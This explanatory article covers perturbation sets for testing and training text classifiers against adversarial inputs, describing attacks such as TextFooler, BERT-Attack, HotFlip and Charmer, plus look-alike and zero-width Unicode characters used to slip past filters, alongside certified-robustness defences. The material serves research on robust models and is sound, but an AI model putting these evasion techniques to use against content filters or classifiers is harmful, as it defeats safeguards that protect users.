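# Word substitution, edit and paraphrase sets for making text models robust

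## What a perturbation set for text is

A perturbation set is the collection of altered versions of an input that an adversary may use against a machine-learning model. For a film review, the set might contain every version with some words swapped for synonyms, every version with a few typos, every paraphrase, or every version with extra text added. A text classifier is robust if it classifies the original text and every member of the set correctly, so any claim of robustness assumes a perturbation set, even if it isn't stated. The set is part of the threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and may change.

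Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe the set informally as the examples that count as equivalent to the original. For language, "equivalent" is a little too strong, because small changes that each roughly keep the meaning can add up to its reversal. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary up to eight near neighbours. They found that merging neighbours of neighbours into classes would put 19,122 words in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A set therefore has to be centred on one original text, with every change measured from there. The distance from one text to another can also differ from the distance back, as in *AdaptDel* (2025), a paper on proving robustness to edits, since an adversary who may delete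 words may be unable to insert them.

### From words to scores and margins

A text model begins with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into units from a fixed vocabulary. These units are whole words in many older models and word pieces in most recent ones. A lookup table then replaces each unit with a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. After training, words with similar uses tend to have vectors that are close together. Further layers combine the vectors into one score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Jia and colleagues' simplest film-review model averages the word vectors, passes the average through a small two-layer network and outputs a single score, which is high for a positive review and low for a negative one.

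Replacing a word replaces its vector. IMDB film reviews average 229 words, and in a review of that length, one replacement moves the average of the word vectors by only 1/229 of the difference between the old and new vectors. A hundred replacements that all shift the average in the same direction move it much further.

The quantity to watch is the margin, the correct class's score minus the best score among the other classes:

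$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} s_c(x)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on text $x$, and $y$ is the correct class. The model is right when the margin is positive. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) defines an attack as successful when some other class's score exceeds the correct class's score. The model is therefore robust on $x$ if the margin stays positive for every text in the set.

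A model can classify the original text confidently and still misclassify a perturbed version. In 92% of the cases where a search algorithm fooled the normally trained network of Jia and colleagues, that network had put more than 70% confidence in the correct class on the original review. The figure was 14% for the network they trained to be robust, whose rare new errors came mostly on reviews where it was already unsure. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where adding one letter changes the label. BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

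### The robust objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training examples small. Robust training replaces each example's loss with the loss on the worst member of its perturbation set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each of the $n$ training examples has a text $x_i$ and a correct label $y_i$. $B(x_i)$ is the perturbation set around $x_i$, including $x_i$ itself, and $x'$ ranges over its members. $L$ is the loss, which is close to zero when the model gives nearly all its probability to the correct class and grows as that probability falls. The inner maximum is the robust loss of one example.

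Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their work on image classifiers around this formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They credit its general form to robust optimisation and, before that, to the statistician Abraham Wald. Their version averages over the whole data distribution and adds a small perturbation to the image. Words can't be perturbed by addition, so the text version takes the maximum over whole altered texts instead. Attacking a model means solving the inner maximisation, and training a robust model means solving the outer minimisation. If the robust loss on an example is near zero, no attack within $B(x_i)$ can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but attacks that use texts outside $B(x_i)$ still might.

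Enlarging the set never lowers the robust loss, so a low loss is easier to reach over a small set. The formula also pairs every altered text with the original's label $y_i$, so if the set contains a text whose correct label has changed, training pushes the model towards a mistake.

This way of thinking about text goes back to spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated the filter and the spammer as two players, with the spammer making whichever changes would get a message past the filter with the least effort. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) then trained linear classifiers, including spam filters, against the deletion of whichever $K$ features would hurt each example most. Their objective is the one above with a particular choice of $B$.

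### Why text has no invisible change

For images, a label-preserving set is easy to define with a single number $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made an image classifier mislabel a photograph by adding a pattern in which every element had size 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explain the effect with a linear score. If each of $n$ pixels shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With many thousands of pixels, invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Because people cannot see the difference, nobody has to check that the photograph still shows the same thing.

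Text has no equivalent of the imperceptible pixel changes used to perturb images. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that a reader can perceive every change to a text, and that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Turning "film" into "films" and turning "riveting" into "baffling" each change one word, but the second changes the meaning far more.

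Measuring distance between word vectors helps somewhat, and most synonym lists rely on it, but ordinary word vectors can place opposites close together. Alzantot and colleagues therefore built their lists from vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They also point out that replacing every word with a close neighbour, without regard to syntax, gives sentences that look odd. Jia and colleagues compare word substitution to image perturbation, since the adversary may change each word a little, as it may change each pixel a little. The comparison is fair as a description of how small changes add up, but it gives no reason to think that the label has survived, so a perturbation set for text needs a separate justification for that.

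### Three demands on a set

A useful perturbation set contains only texts that keep the original's correct label, includes the changes real attackers make, and can be searched or bounded.

Keeping the label usually means keeping the meaning, but a change can preserve the meaning and still alter the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, for which swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct answer. So a synonym list that preserves labels for one task may change them for another. Evidence that a change preserves the label has to come from people. When Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews, 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study reports no matching figure for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how much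 of the remaining 7.7% comes from the attack and how much from ordinary disagreement.

Researchers have neglected the demand about real attackers most, if Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) are right. They argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defending against small perturbations study games with no connection to any specific security concern. They list what an attacker may do, from changes that no human could detect, through changes that need only preserve the content, to any input at all. For example, pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it, so a defence against invisible pixel changes would do little to stop them. Further along the list, an attacker may have no original text to stay close to. This is often the case with jailbreaks, which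 are inputs that make a safety-trained language model give help it was trained to refuse.

Wong and Kolter make this demand measurable. When someone has really altered an original, the set around that original should contain a close approximation of the altered version. They tested the idea on images, but it also applies to text. One can collect messages that real evaders wrote, together with their originals, and count how many fall inside the sets around the originals.

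A perturbation set for text is too large to run a model on every member, so it needs a structure that makes it possible to search or bound. Under the substitution rules of Jia and colleagues, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ permitted variants and the largest has $10^{271}$. Thirty-odd words with eight alternatives each are enough to produce the median figure. In the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the permitted replacements depended on the text as altered so far, so one swap could allow or rule out another. Jia and colleagues fixed each word's list from the original text. Every combination of choices from the lists is then in the set, and a proof can start by treating each word separately. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still uses this form. Each word may become any of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in a space of word vectors, and the model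 must give the correct label for every combination.

These demands conflict, as a review sentence from Morris and colleagues shows: "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." If the set allows only "unexpectedly" for "surprisingly" and "gripping" for "riveting", it has four members, all positive, and a few runs of the model can check them all, but no attacker would keep to it. If every word instead has a list of near neighbours, the set is still easy to describe and search, but TextFooler, an attack that works this way, turned the last phrase into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the result as negative, and it is hard to say that BERT was wrong. The lists are convenient because each word's substitutes are chosen without regard to the other words, but this also means that the combined substitutions can produce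 a review with a different meaning.

An attacker who can rewrite freely might produce "Thanks to Jagger, Stoppard and Apted I was glued to my seat, and a bit weepy by the end." The label still holds, and a person trying to get past a filter might well write this. But no word list generates it, and no one has a simple description of all such rewrites that a proof could use. Tightening the word lists also excludes some valid texts. When Morris and colleagues raised their similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of the earlier successes were probably texts that should never have been in the set, but the success rate doesn't distinguish them from the valid texts that the stricter filter discarded.

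### Why robust accuracy lies between two measurable numbers

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model is right for every member of the set. With $10^{31}$ members per input, nobody can compute it directly, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on it.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack tries some members of the set, and if it finds one that the model gets wrong, the input is certainly not robust. If it finds none, a better search might still find one, but accuracy under attack counts the input as a success.

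Certified accuracy comes from below. Here a proof, for instance one that computes limits on the model's scores over the whole set, shows that no member changes the correct prediction. If the proof goes through, the input is certainly robust. If it fails, the model may still be robust and the limits merely too loose, and certified accuracy counts those cases as failures. The original text belongs to its own set, so clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, caps the whole chain:

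$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Jia and colleagues measured both sides for the same type of network, trained in three ways, on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered copies added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Against a bound on the robust loss | 74.2% | 75.0% |

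In the bottom row, the two numbers determine robust accuracy almost exactly. Of the reviews, 742 have a proof, 250 are misclassified either before or after the attack, and only 8 remain undecided. Most of the 250 were misclassified before any attack, since this network's clean accuracy was 81%, against 89% for the standard one. The middle row leaves a much wider range, as the network might withstand every substitution on a third of the reviews or on hardly any. Its low certified figure is weak evidence of fragility, because this kind of proof tends to give loose bounds on networks that weren't trained to tighten them.

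The chain holds only if every figure is for the same perturbation set and the same test inputs, and only if "certified" means correct as well as stable. In *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying language models, a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every text within a given number of changed tokens, however the changes were made. A model that answers "positive" to everything meets this guarantee for any number of changes, and on a test set split evenly between two classes it would have a certified accuracy of 50%.

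The choice of denominator can be just as misleading. On a set of questions sorted by topic, Bouri and colleagues report 88.6% accuracy under one attack for a network with 63.3% clean accuracy, although by the chain above accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy. They attacked only inputs that the network already classified correctly, so the figure is about 56% when computed over all test inputs. They also describe 90.7%, the same network's result under another attack, as "certified robust accuracy". That figure measures only what one search failed to break, so it belongs at the upper end of the bracket, and they report no certified accuracy for the lower end.

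## Building a set of word substitutions

A word-substitution set starts from one substitution list per word. If $S(x,i)$ is the list for the $i$-th word of a text $x$, with the original word always on it, the set contains every text that takes one entry from each list:

$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows the attack TextFooler moving a BERT-based classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative by changing one word, "Perfect" to "Spotless", in "Perfect performance by the actor". TextAttack is a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from four components: a goal, a search method, a transformation that proposes replacements, and constraints that reject some of them. Only the transformation and the constraints determine which texts the adversary may use, so readers need to know both to interpret an attack's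 success rate.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of substitutions is a thesaurus. WordNet, a large lexical database of English, groups synonyms by sense, so a word with several senses belongs to several groups. PWWS, an attack from 2019, takes candidates from all of them. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) shows the problem with the review sentence "I highly recommend it". "Recommend" shares a group with "commend" in the sense of praising something, and another with "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. All three become candidates, but "I highly urge it" doesn't fit a film review. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still takes its candidates from WordNet, and one of its sample substitutions changes only the capitalization, from "Average" to "average".

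Word vectors supply neighbours for every word in their vocabulary, but those neighbours often include opposites, which occur in the same contexts. In GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct this by moving existing vectors so as to minimise a cost:

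$$\sum_{(u,w)\in \text{Ant}} \max(0,\, 1-d(u,w)) \;+ \sum_{(u,w)\in \text{Syn}} d(u,w) \;+ \sum_{u}\sum_{w\in N(u)} \max(0,\, d(u,w)-d_0(u,w))$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two moved vectors, and $d_0$ is the same quantity before the move. Ant and Syn are lists of known antonym and synonym pairs, and $N(u)$ contains the words that started out near $u$. An antonym pair adds to the loss until its vectors are at right angles, so minimising the loss pushes the two words apart only up to that point. A synonym pair adds to the loss until its vectors point the same way. The last sum penalises original neighbours that have moved further apart, so when a word moves, its neighbours tend to move with it.

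Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases to adjust word vectors. The procedure ran in under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

Counter-fitting only partly repairs the vectors. "Expensive" lost "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as close neighbours but gained "afford". The words nearest to "British" became "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", most of which would change or break the phrase "a British film". On a benchmark of word similarity, GloVe's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, while individual annotators average 0.78. In another collection of vectors, counter-fitting left "dinner" too similar to "breakfast" and "groom" too similar to "bride". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using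 Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) criticises counter-fitting for moving each pair without considering where other words lie, and proposes a successor that does. The attacks and defences described below still use the 2016 method.

A thesaurus or a table of word vectors gives the same substitutes for a word whatever sentence it appears in. For "The restaurant service was poor", a vector list may include "broke" as a substitute for "poor", when the sentence needs a word like "terrible". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), the source of this example, takes substitutes from BERT instead. BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the surrounding text, so BAE hides a word and keeps BERT's 50 most likely replacements.

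Hiding the word leaves BERT with no information about what it was. In "the food was good", "bad" fits the gap as well as "good" does. BAE therefore filters its candidates by part of speech and by the similarity of the whole sentence to the original, and for sentiment tasks it also uses the counter-fitted vectors to remove antonyms.

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) let BERT see the word being replaced, which steers its predictions towards related words. In their example, "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily predict "dog" if "cat" were hidden. Leaving the words visible also lets one pass of BERT over the sentence produce candidates for every position. They still had to remove antonyms for sentiment tasks, and they acknowledge that some of the remaining candidates are antonyms or irrelevant words. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and for these words the attack combines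 candidate pieces. With 48 candidates per piece, a three-piece word has $48^3 = 110{,}592$ combinations, which the attack ranks by their probability under BERT.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, an attack that can replace a word, insert one (turning "I recommend" into "I highly recommend"), or merge two words into one. Insertions and merges change the text's length, so the results no longer fit the formula for $B(x)$. Since the three operations together can turn any text into any other, only CLARE's thresholds and its limit on the number of changes keep the set near the original.

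### How many candidates, and how close

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours whose vectors have a cosine above 0.7 with the original word's vector, and drops those with a different part of speech. It then drops those that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Alzantot and colleagues had taken only eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 and used a language model to choose the best four. For vectors of length one, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, so TextFooler's lists are longer and include words less similar to the original.

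| Set | Source of candidates | Candidates per word | Main limit | Text behind the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors | 8, cut to 4 | Distance 0.5 | Text as altered so far |
| Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 | Distance, plus a language-model filter at test time | Original |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | Cosine 0.7, plus sentence similarity | Original word, altered sentence |
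| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 48 in TextAttack | Sentence similarity 0.2 in TextAttack | Original |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 50 | Sentence similarity 0.8 | Text as altered so far |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, word hidden | Varies | Probability 0.005, sentence similarity 0.7 | Original |

RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reuses CLARE's thresholds. Thresholds sometimes change when an attack is reimplemented. For BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan give a sentence similarity threshold of 0.8, while TextAttack's version uses 0.936 over a window of 15 words.

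In BERT-Attack, attacks succeed more often with longer candidate lists, while the automatic similarity score falls by less than 2%. Many of the candidates at the end of the list add little, though. When Li, Ma and colleagues removed the less probable candidates, the accuracy of a film-review classifier under attack rose only from 11.4% to 12.4%.

Filtering substitutions by context matters far more. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept TextFooler's word lists but used GPT-2, a language model, to reject candidates that fit the sentence badly. The attack success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0% on restaurant reviews and from 56.1% to 23.1% on news articles. More than half of the original successes on each task therefore seem to have needed an ill-fitting word.

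### How large the set becomes

Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words with eight alternatives each. Every position then has nine options, counting the original word, and the set has

$$9^{10} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$$

members, or about 3.5 billion. At a thousand sentences per second, checking them all would take 40 days. With 50 alternatives per word, as TextFooler allows, the same sentence has $51^{10}$ variants, about $10^{17}$.

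The median set size for IMDB reviews, $10^{31}$, is about $3 \times 10^{21}$ times the size of the ten-word set. Thirty-odd words with full substitution lists are enough to produce a set that large, so most words in a typical review must add little or nothing to the set's size, partly because many words have no close neighbours.

A cap on the number of changed words shrinks short texts' sets dramatically. Alzantot and colleagues let the attacker change at most 20% of a review's words. In the ten-word sentence that means at most two changes, which leaves

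$$1 + 10 \cdot 8 + 45 \cdot 8^2 = 2{,}961$$

texts, few enough to check one by one. The same cap on a text of 100 words with eight alternatives each still leaves more than $10^{38}$, so for long texts a cap limits how far the text can drift but doesn't make exhaustive checking possible.

### Lists from the original text or from the altered one

In the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, the substitution lists depend on the text as altered so far, so the language model has to run again at every step. The attack can also change the same position repeatedly. Each new word is within a distance of 0.5 from the word it replaces, but after three changes the word may be as far as 1.5 from the original.

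Jia and colleagues computed every list of substitutes from the original text and allowed each position to change only once. CLARE similarly bans repeated changes, and Li, Zhang and colleagues justify the ban with an example in which one step merges "New York" into "Seattle" and the next replaces "Seattle" with "Boston".

TextFooler falls between the two approaches. It chooses substitutes from the neighbours of the original word, and the paper's text describes comparing the altered sentence with the original. The published pseudocode, however, compares each new version with the one before it, so a long series of small changes can pass the similarity check at every step and still end far from the original sentence.

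Jia and colleagues also changed the language-model filter. A replacement $\tilde{x}_i$ stays on the list only if

$$\log P(\text{passage with } \tilde{x}_i) \;\ge\; \log P(\text{original passage}) - 5$$

where the passage runs six words to either side. Alzantot and colleagues' slower language model could use only one word on each side. With natural logarithms, the limit of 5 means that a replacement may make the passage up to about 150 times less probable.

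They applied this filter only at test time. During training, they required the model to be robust to every neighbour on the unfiltered lists, including those that make the sentence read badly, because they thought a model trained on filtered lists might specialise to the substitutions that one particular language model allows. The filtered set lies inside the unfiltered one, so a model that is robust to the larger set is also robust to the smaller one, but training for the larger set is harder.

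Fixed lists have a weakness too, because the filter scores each replacement with all the other words in their original form. Two replacements can each pass alone but clash when they appear together. In one altered review from the tests of Jia and colleagues, Jim Carrey "stars in this handsome movie" instead of "shines in this beautiful movie", and the reviewer later "watched this in theatres too many time". The review is still recognisably positive but clumsily written.

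The lists can also distort what a model learns. A word outside the vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors has no list, so an adversary can't replace it, and robust training encourages a model to rely on it. Jia and colleagues therefore deleted all such words from the reviews before giving them to the model. The same incentive presumably remains for words in the vocabulary that have no neighbours, which make up almost half of the vocabulary.

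The effect of the choice of rule on attack success is hard to isolate. TextAttack includes a faster version of the 2018 attack that compares each replacement with the original word and uses up to five words of context. On film reviews, it fooled a recurrent network 73% of the time and changed 4.0% of the words, compared with the 97% and 14.7% that Alzantot and colleagues reported for the original. Morris and colleagues expected the stricter rules to lower the success rate, but the two experiments also used different networks and samples of reviews.

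### Why one symbol per synonym group fails

Giving all neighbouring words the same vector makes a model robust to swaps without special training or proof, because a swap leaves its input unchanged, but it also erases distinctions the model needs. When Jia and colleagues tried this, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up sharing one vector. These included "good" and "bad", so a sentiment classifier could not distinguish praise from complaint.

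Merging joins any two words linked by a chain of neighbours, however far apart they are. An adversary who can swap the same position repeatedly can follow the same chains, which is another reason for the ban on repeated swaps. With a fixed list, "good" can become only one of its own neighbours.

Merging does little outside the giant class. Of the remaining 30,878 words, 24,389 have no neighbours to merge with. Only the other 6,489, or 13% of the vocabulary, fall into smaller groups where the shortcut might work.

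### Candidate generation in 2025 and 2026

Language models have not replaced the standard definitions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still gives each word its $k$ nearest neighbours within a fixed distance and seeks a guarantee over all combinations of substitutions. In *SEP-Attack* (2026), the attacker replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from per-word synonym sets. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses GloVe vectors to guide a genetic search, much as Alzantot and colleagues did in 2018. *LBA* (2026) also uses only synonym substitution. Its attacker sees only the predicted label, has a limited number of queries, and looks for the text that fools the model while being as fluent and as similar to the original as possible.

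More recent attacks can work without a list. A baseline in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instructs a language model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, retrying up to twenty times until the result is misclassified. The substitution set is then whatever the language model returns, which depends on the model, the instruction and chance, so a defender can sample from it but has no fixed lists over which to prove robustness. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that unguided changes such as synonym swaps almost never fool GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, and then let language models rewrite the whole text and score its similarity to the original.

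## Building a set of typos and character edits

A set of character edits needs only an alphabet, the kinds of edit the adversary may make and a limit on how many, whereas a word-substitution set depends on a synonym list. The limit is often set on the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

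Let $S$ and $T$ be two strings, and let $S'$ and $T'$ be the same strings without their first characters. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise

$$d(S,T)=\begin{cases} d(S',T') & \text{if the first characters match}\\ 1+\min\{d(S',T'),\; d(S',T),\; d(S,T')\} & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

The three options in the second line substitute the first character of $S$, delete it, or insert the first character of $T$ in front of it.

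*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello" and "Haloo". Both start with "H", so the distance between them equals that between "ello" and "aloo". Substituting "a" for "e" takes one edit and leaves "llo" and "loo". These both start with "l", which leaves "lo" and "oo", and a second substitution makes them equal. Deleting "e" or inserting "a" instead also takes one edit, but it leaves strings of unequal length, which need at least one more. The distance is therefore 2.

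Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "nosie" for "noise", is a single typing mistake but counts as two edits, so a limit of one edit excludes a very common typo.

These sets grow quickly with the length of the text and the number of edits allowed. With 26 lower-case letters, 281 strings lie within one edit of "hello": the word itself, 4 shorter strings, 125 others of the same length and 151 longer ones. The film-review sentences that Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked average about 106 characters. More than ten million strings lie within two edits of a sentence that long, with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

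### Which edits the set allows

Most sets in use are narrower than "any edit up to a limit", or limit something other than the number of edits.

| Set | What the adversary may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit up to a limit | Insert, delete or substitute any character | Hello → Haloo |
| Neighbouring keys | Replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | seen → sern |
| Inside words only | Swap, drop, add or mistype letters, but never the first or last | beautiful → beuatiful |
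| Look-alike characters | Replace a letter with one that looks the same | Latin "a" → Cyrillic "а" |
| Invisible characters | Insert characters that display as nothing | a zero-width space within a word |

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used neighbouring keys. They wanted to compare a proof that covers all variants at once with a check of every variant, so they needed a set small enough to list. Each letter could become one fixed neighbour, and a sentence could contain at most three typos. The review sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, which gives

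$$26 + \binom{26}{2} + \binom{26}{3} = 26 + 325 + 2{,}600 = 2{,}951$$

altered versions. If each letter could become any of the other 25, there would be 40,828,775. Even with one neighbour per letter, the largest set in their film-review test data had 1,436,026 members.

Checking every member of the set gives the exact robust accuracy. A normally trained network with 79.8% clean accuracy had 36.5% accuracy under attack, but it classified only 10.3% of the sentences correctly under every permitted combination of typos. In the sentence above, the attack missed the change from "seen" to "sern", which turned the prediction from negative to positive.

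In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) cite studies in which people could read words with jumbled middles as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Their attack therefore leaves those letters alone, and it also skips very common words and words shorter than four letters. People assigned the original sentiment to 48 of 50 attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

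The rule is meant to keep text readable, but attackers have no reason to leave the first letter unchanged. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, also found no evidence in the psychology literature that the first and last letters must stay fixed for people to understand a text. One of the real German errors they collected, "zieht" for "sieht", changes the first letter.

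Readers can usually see a change to text, but look-alike and invisible characters change the string the computer stores while the text looks the same or nearly the same. For example, a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" have different code numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 characters that an attacker can insert into a sentence any number of times without a reader noticing. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models read source code, also uses a backspace character that hides other characters and a control character that reverses the display order.

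Edit distance is a poor limit for these sets because a hundred invisible zero-width spaces count as a hundred edits, while changing "now" to "not" counts as one and can reverse a recommendation. Real attackers do use zero-width characters. *Fall of Giants* describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put them into malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters survive being sent as text messages and display identically on Android and iOS.

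### Why one changed letter matters so much

A word-piece tokenizer probably keeps a common word like "beautiful" whole, but it splits "beuatiful" into shorter pieces, perhaps "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". The model must then infer the word from an unfamiliar combination of pieces.

A model that reads whole words replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown word" unit, whereas fragments keep part of the word. Yet Pruthi and colleagues found that misspellings hurt BERT, which reads word pieces, more than a smaller network that reads whole words. When an adversary could make one edit per review, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, while the smaller network's fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. Nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" gives the whole-word network the same input, so the adversary has few choices. Each misspelling can give BERT a different input, which lets the adversary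 pick the most harmful one.

Some misspellings also get vectors close to those of unrelated words. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) examined the word vectors inside a network that reads characters. Changing "local" to "loral" made "moral" the nearest word, and changing "talk" to "taln" made "tall" the nearest.

### Attacks at the character level

HotFlip uses the model's own gradients to decide which letter to change. The network represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which letter it is. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ moves the 1, and the gradient gives an estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change:

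$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position, so the attacker doesn't have to try them all. The search keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts and extends them one edit at a time. HotFlip had to change an average of 4.18% of the characters to fool a news topic classifier. It succeeded on more than 90% of stories even when it had to make the model at least 90% confident in a wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic of a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from World to Science/Technology.

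Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed an edit only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, which rules out changes like "now" to "not". When they asked people to sort stories by topic, median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions.

Belinkov and Bisk added errors to the source text of translation systems, without searching for the worst ones, and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. A German-to-English system that read word pieces scored 34.2 on clean text. Swapping two letters in every word of at least four letters reduced the score to 3.4, and one mistyped key per word reduced it to 0.6. Most people make far fewer errors than this, so Belinkov and Bisk also substituted real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. These affected about 40% of the German words and reduced the score to 10.7.

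Training a German system on scrambled words and keyboard typos barely helped it handle real errors. It scored 15.6 on them, compared with 14.0 without such training and 34.6 when trained on real errors. In a sample of about 40 real errors, roughly a third came from how words sound and another third from omitted letters, and the artificial errors included neither kind. Many of the real errors, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren", are one edit from the correct word, so a general edit-distance set would contain them, although the keyboard set doesn't. A different mix of artificial errors worked better in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), recovering between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to real errors.

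"Bad Characters", an attack by Boucher and colleagues, uses edits that readers can't see. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checkers, describes and reuses it. The attack inserts look-alikes, invisible characters and control characters that delete text or change its direction, so the tokenizer produces unknown or wrong units. It needs only the model's scores. Differential evolution, a search procedure, combines and mutates candidate edits to lower the correct answer's score, within a limit on the number of changes. In the fact-checking experiments, the attack often altered the names and main verbs that a claim depended on.

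Charmer, the attack of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, searches the general edit-distance set. It first tries a space at every position and between every pair of characters, one at a time, and picks the 20 places where this raises the loss most. It then tries every character of the alphabet in those places, keeps the most harmful result, and repeats until the model errs or it has made ten edits. On film-review sentences, it fooled BERT every time, with 1.47 edits on average. TextFooler, which swaps whole words, succeeded 95.2% of the time, with an average edit distance of 17.2. A faster version of Charmer fooled Llama 2-Chat 7B, a language model from 2023, on 95.5% of such sentences with about 2.6 edits. Charmer has no rule against producing real words, so some of its successes may have changed the correct label.

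### Undoing the edits before the model reads them

A defence can correct the text first, without changing the classifier. Ordinary spell-checking recovers only part of the lost performance. When Belinkov and Bisk ran German text with real errors through Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell checker raised BLEU from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 for clean text. On Czech text, it made the translation slightly worse.

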